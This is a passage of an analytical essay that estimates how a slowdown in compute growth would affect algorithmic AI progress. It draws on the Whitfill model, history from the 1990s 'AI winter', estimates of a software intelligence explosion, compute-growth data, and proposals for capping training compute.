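Growth rates in these formulas are logarithmic, so a quantity that quadruples each year grows at a rate of ln 4, or about 1.39. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth rates of both A and the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share training methods but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A common slope explained 91 percent of the variation, and 95 percent after correcting for models whose size was out of proportion to their training text. Most of these time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute.

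This supports the first equation but doesn't test the second, which matters more here. Compute and time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the data can't show how algorithms respond to a slowdown. The second equation also leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues admit that this omission is contestable and that it rules out by assumption a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more hardware.

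Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI agents would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them would have to happen during the slowdown. Allowing for the flattening at the top of the line raised the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

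### The model at winter growth rates

Training compute grew between about 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold a year before 2010, and we assume it now grows 4.1-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from the growth in time horizons that algorithms currently improve 3.5-fold a year, with a range of about 2-fold to 37-fold. The model then gives the following results.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic growth, share of present rate | Algorithmic gain per year | Time horizon doubles every |
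|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 100% | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| 1.6-fold | 33% | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| 1.5-fold | 29% | 1.4-fold | 24 months |
| 1.3-fold | 19% | 1.3-fold | 38 months |

The second column gives ratios of logarithms. For 1.3-fold growth, the ratio is ln 1.3 / ln 4.1, or 0.262/1.411. A tenfold algorithmic gain takes under two years at the present rate and would take five to ten years at winter rates.

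Continued hiring of researchers would partly offset a slowdown in compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third, and they put the growth of OpenAI's staff at 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continued at that pace while compute growth slowed to winter rates, algorithmic growth would be 51 to 60 percent of its present rate by their formula. They think a compute slowdown would probably slow hiring too, since the same investment pays for both.

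If experimental compute instead stopped growing permanently, and β were 1 (an illustrative value), A would gain the same absolute amount every year. Algorithms would be about 14 times better after ten years, compared with 300,000 times at the present rate. The growth rate would halve within ten months. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on future computing, guesses that the halving would take two or three years, partly because companies would learn to use their existing staff and chips better.

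### Why the winter cannot settle it

Compute grew about 2,500-fold from 1990 to 2010. If today's relationship between compute and algorithmic progress had held then, algorithms would have improved about 1,000-fold, with a range of about 170-fold to 6,600-fold because of the uncertainty in compute growth.

Nobody can say how fast algorithms improved overall during the winter. The statistical studies of algorithmic efficiency begin in 2012, and only scattered comparisons exist for the winter. The gains in these range from less than twofold to more than a thousandfold, so an average would depend entirely on which tasks were included.

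What remains is the history of particular ideas, and it can be read in two ways.

On a hopeful reading, algorithmic progress could continue through a slowdown, because the winter's discoveries required little computing. Deriving the vanishing gradient and the variance rule for starting weights took only algebra, and LSTM and convolution worked on ordinary workstations. Scarcity also gave people a reason to look for methods that needed less computation, such as contrastive divergence and Platt's algorithm. Researchers still make discoveries that require little computing, such as Muon.

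But that list was compiled in hindsight. It includes LSTM and convolution because later systems used them, and it mostly omits the ideas that other people worked on for years without success. It is therefore good evidence that important ideas can be found on small machines, but poor evidence of how often this happens. It probably also omits some good ideas whose value is not yet recognized, since Fukushima's network used rectified units three decades before anyone showed what they did for deep networks.

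On the pessimistic reading, researchers found the ideas but couldn't tell which ones mattered, and the ideas were much less useful on the machines of the day. Karpathy's experiment with the 1989 zip-code network comes closest to measuring this, and in it later techniques soon stopped helping unless the network was made larger. If hardware had stayed at its 1998 level, researchers would still have built good check readers, but not AlexNet.

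This reading is weakened by how few people worked on neural networks during the winter. Labour and compute were both scarce, so either could explain the slow progress. If labour really has two thirds of the weight, progress was slow mainly because there were too few people.

Neither reading of the winter applies to a freeze in compute, because compute kept growing throughout. Much of the progress that looks like ingenuity under fixed constraints also depended on researchers getting faster computers every few years.

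On balance, the winter is decent evidence that discovery doesn't stop when compute is scarce. But we can't tell from it whether algorithmic growth falls by half, by four fifths or by some other amount, and the forecasts depend on that number.

### Scale-dependence cuts both ways

If a method's value depends on the size of the model that uses it, the past rate of progress is a poor guide to the rate under fixed compute. Forethought describes two opposite consequences of this in its notes on scale-dependent algorithms.

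Gundlach's results suggest that algorithmic efficiency would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. In the version Forethought used, efficiency doubled about every seven months from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of that slower gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so without another discovery of that size the doubling time would be far longer.

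The second raises them, or at least widens the range. Forethought imagines a separate pool of possible improvements at each level of compute. A pool opens when machines become large enough for its methods to show an advantage, and researchers gradually use it up. The pools may differ in size, so if one that opens at 10^32 FLOP is much richer than those at 10^27, a later freeze at the higher level could still leave room for very fast progress. A method that gives a 3-fold improvement today might also give a 100-fold improvement if someone found it later, on bigger machines.

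This picture suggests a difference from the 1990s that Forethought does not mention. Researchers have more time to explore each scale of compute when it grows by half each year than when it quadruples. With faster growth, they may miss many ideas before moving on. A slowdown now might therefore begin with several productive years, as researchers return to scales they had rushed through. There is no direct evidence for this, and much depends on how many of the missed ideas are useful.

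### Could AI labour replace the missing chips?

Tom Davidson of Forethought asks what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The standard objection is that research requires experiments, which need compute, so past some point extra researchers would only wait their turn to run them.

Economists' formulas turn this objection into a speed limit. If compute and labour carry equal weight and the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, then even unlimited labour can speed up progress by at most

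2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Estimates from the wider economy imply limits between 2 and 100. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7, which implies a limit of around 6.

Davidson thinks most of these limits are too low for AI research. The economic studies come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also account for more workers but not for cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments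 on the same chips. There are several routes to better AI, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible given what abundant labour could do, such as stopping bad runs early and designing better tests.

That last argument rests on judgement, as Davidson more or less says. In 2025 Davidson put the chance of a very large explosion, a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (A × C) in under a year with no new hardware, at 10 to 40 percent. A smaller one looks more likely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put the chance that software alone compresses more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance that it compresses more than ten years at about 20 percent.

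Anson Ho disagrees with models of a software explosion more than with Davidson's odds. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out that these models attribute gains to research effort that partly came from bigger training runs. If so, they overstate what research alone can do. However, Ho's best guess for software progress is now about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, which is faster than several of those models assume. Better training data might also get around the bottleneck. Ho puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of progress in a year at about 15 percent, which is within Davidson's range.

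The winter offers little evidence about how abundant research labour would affect progress during a slowdown in computing, since nobody had such labour then. It does suggest that work needing little computing or data would speed up first. Thousands of tireless researchers in 1991 could have derived the vanishing gradient, the variance rule and perhaps LSTM within weeks. They would still have needed computing power and data to find out that convolutional networks would overtake kernel methods on large collections of photographs.

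Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't test the fixed-compute case either, because the company was not short of new chips. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but the acceleration happened while compute spending was growing.

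### Starting from a much larger base

A slowdown today would still leave researchers with many AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million. A tenth of OpenAI's chips, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, would perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. That is enough to repeat the experiments behind multi-head latent attention about 13,000 times, and those experiments were among the most compute-intensive in Barnett's catalogue.

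Not all of that computing power is available for research. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so companies will be tempted to use research chips to serve paying customers. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, in addition to those used for their experiments. Compute is also distributed very unevenly among developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and companies like those two find it harder to run experiments. They resemble the research groups of the 1990s more than the leading laboratories do, except that they can copy what the leaders publish.

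Far more people work on neural networks now than during the winter, and AI systems do part of the research. Both changes should make progress less sensitive to compute than it was then. But the easy ideas may already have been found, and no one has good measurements of whether the difficulty of finding new ones has grown faster than the number of researchers.

### How fast will computing grow?

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Additions to that total are growing more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow towards 2.5-fold a year.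 In the Whitfill model, that would reduce algorithmic growth to about 65 percent of its present rate.

The leading AI companies have increased their computing faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of working AI chips at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing and quadruple theirs each year, while the world's triples, reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require more than doubling annual investment from a base of about $1 trillion.

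Construction times also slow the growth of computing. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. The trend at the time implied a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

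In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion, according to TMTPost's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*. It cut its forecast of the total area of AI chips shipped by only 17 percent, though that figure covers 2026 to 2030 rather than 2030 alone. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) lists the reasons as slower revenue growth at the leading laboratories, tighter financing and delays to American data centres.

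*Slowdown After 2028* projects that the computing power of the largest training systems will grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, then take another 22 years to grow 2,000-fold again. That power was growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies were spending more on each system. Once spending levels off, growth will come only from chip performance per dollar, which improves about 1.4-fold a year. One commenter estimates a higher rate after the slowdown, about 1.56-fold a year.

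Either figure falls within the range for the years before 2010. So if AI does not pay for ever larger investments, growth in computing could slow to about its rate during the winter by the early 2030s, though from a base many orders of magnitude higher. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a halt, or "wall", since even flat spending adds chips for years and companies can keep training new models on the chips they already have.

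### Caps on training compute

Governments could also slow computing on purpose. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so they would also restrict research on algorithms, a step they call controversial.

At that rate, it would take a little over four years for a model trained at the cap to match one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. But if efficiency at fixed compute doubles only every 13 months, it would take about seven years. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would hold longer than its supporters feared, which weakens the case for policing research. The 13-month figure comes from small models and one large discovery, so seven years is a rough estimate at best.

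The same reasoning counts against plans that let compute grow while holding algorithms back. *AI 2040*, as Forethought describes it, would increase the largest training runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Larger machines would make it easier to notice methods whose benefits depend on scale, so suppressing those methods would get harder every year.

A cap on the size of training runs does not limit experimental compute, because thousands of runs just under the cap would be legal. Most of the methods in Barnett's catalogue came from experiments below 10^24 FLOP. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A limit at that level would not have applied to those models. Tadepalli argues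 instead for rules that restrict the compute companies use for research and development. Such rules would directly affect E in the Whitfill model, but inspectors would have to distinguish experiments from a data centre's other workloads.

The winter also suggests a risk in lifting a cap on computing. For years, researchers lacked the hardware and data to make full use of the winter's methods, and once they had both, results improved very quickly. Untested ideas could accumulate in a similar way under a long cap. Anyone planning one would need to decide how fast to relax it as well as where to set it.

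Limits based on what models can do avoid part of this problem, because they tighten as algorithms improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set common limits using pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. But pretraining loss would not capture any gains from the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.
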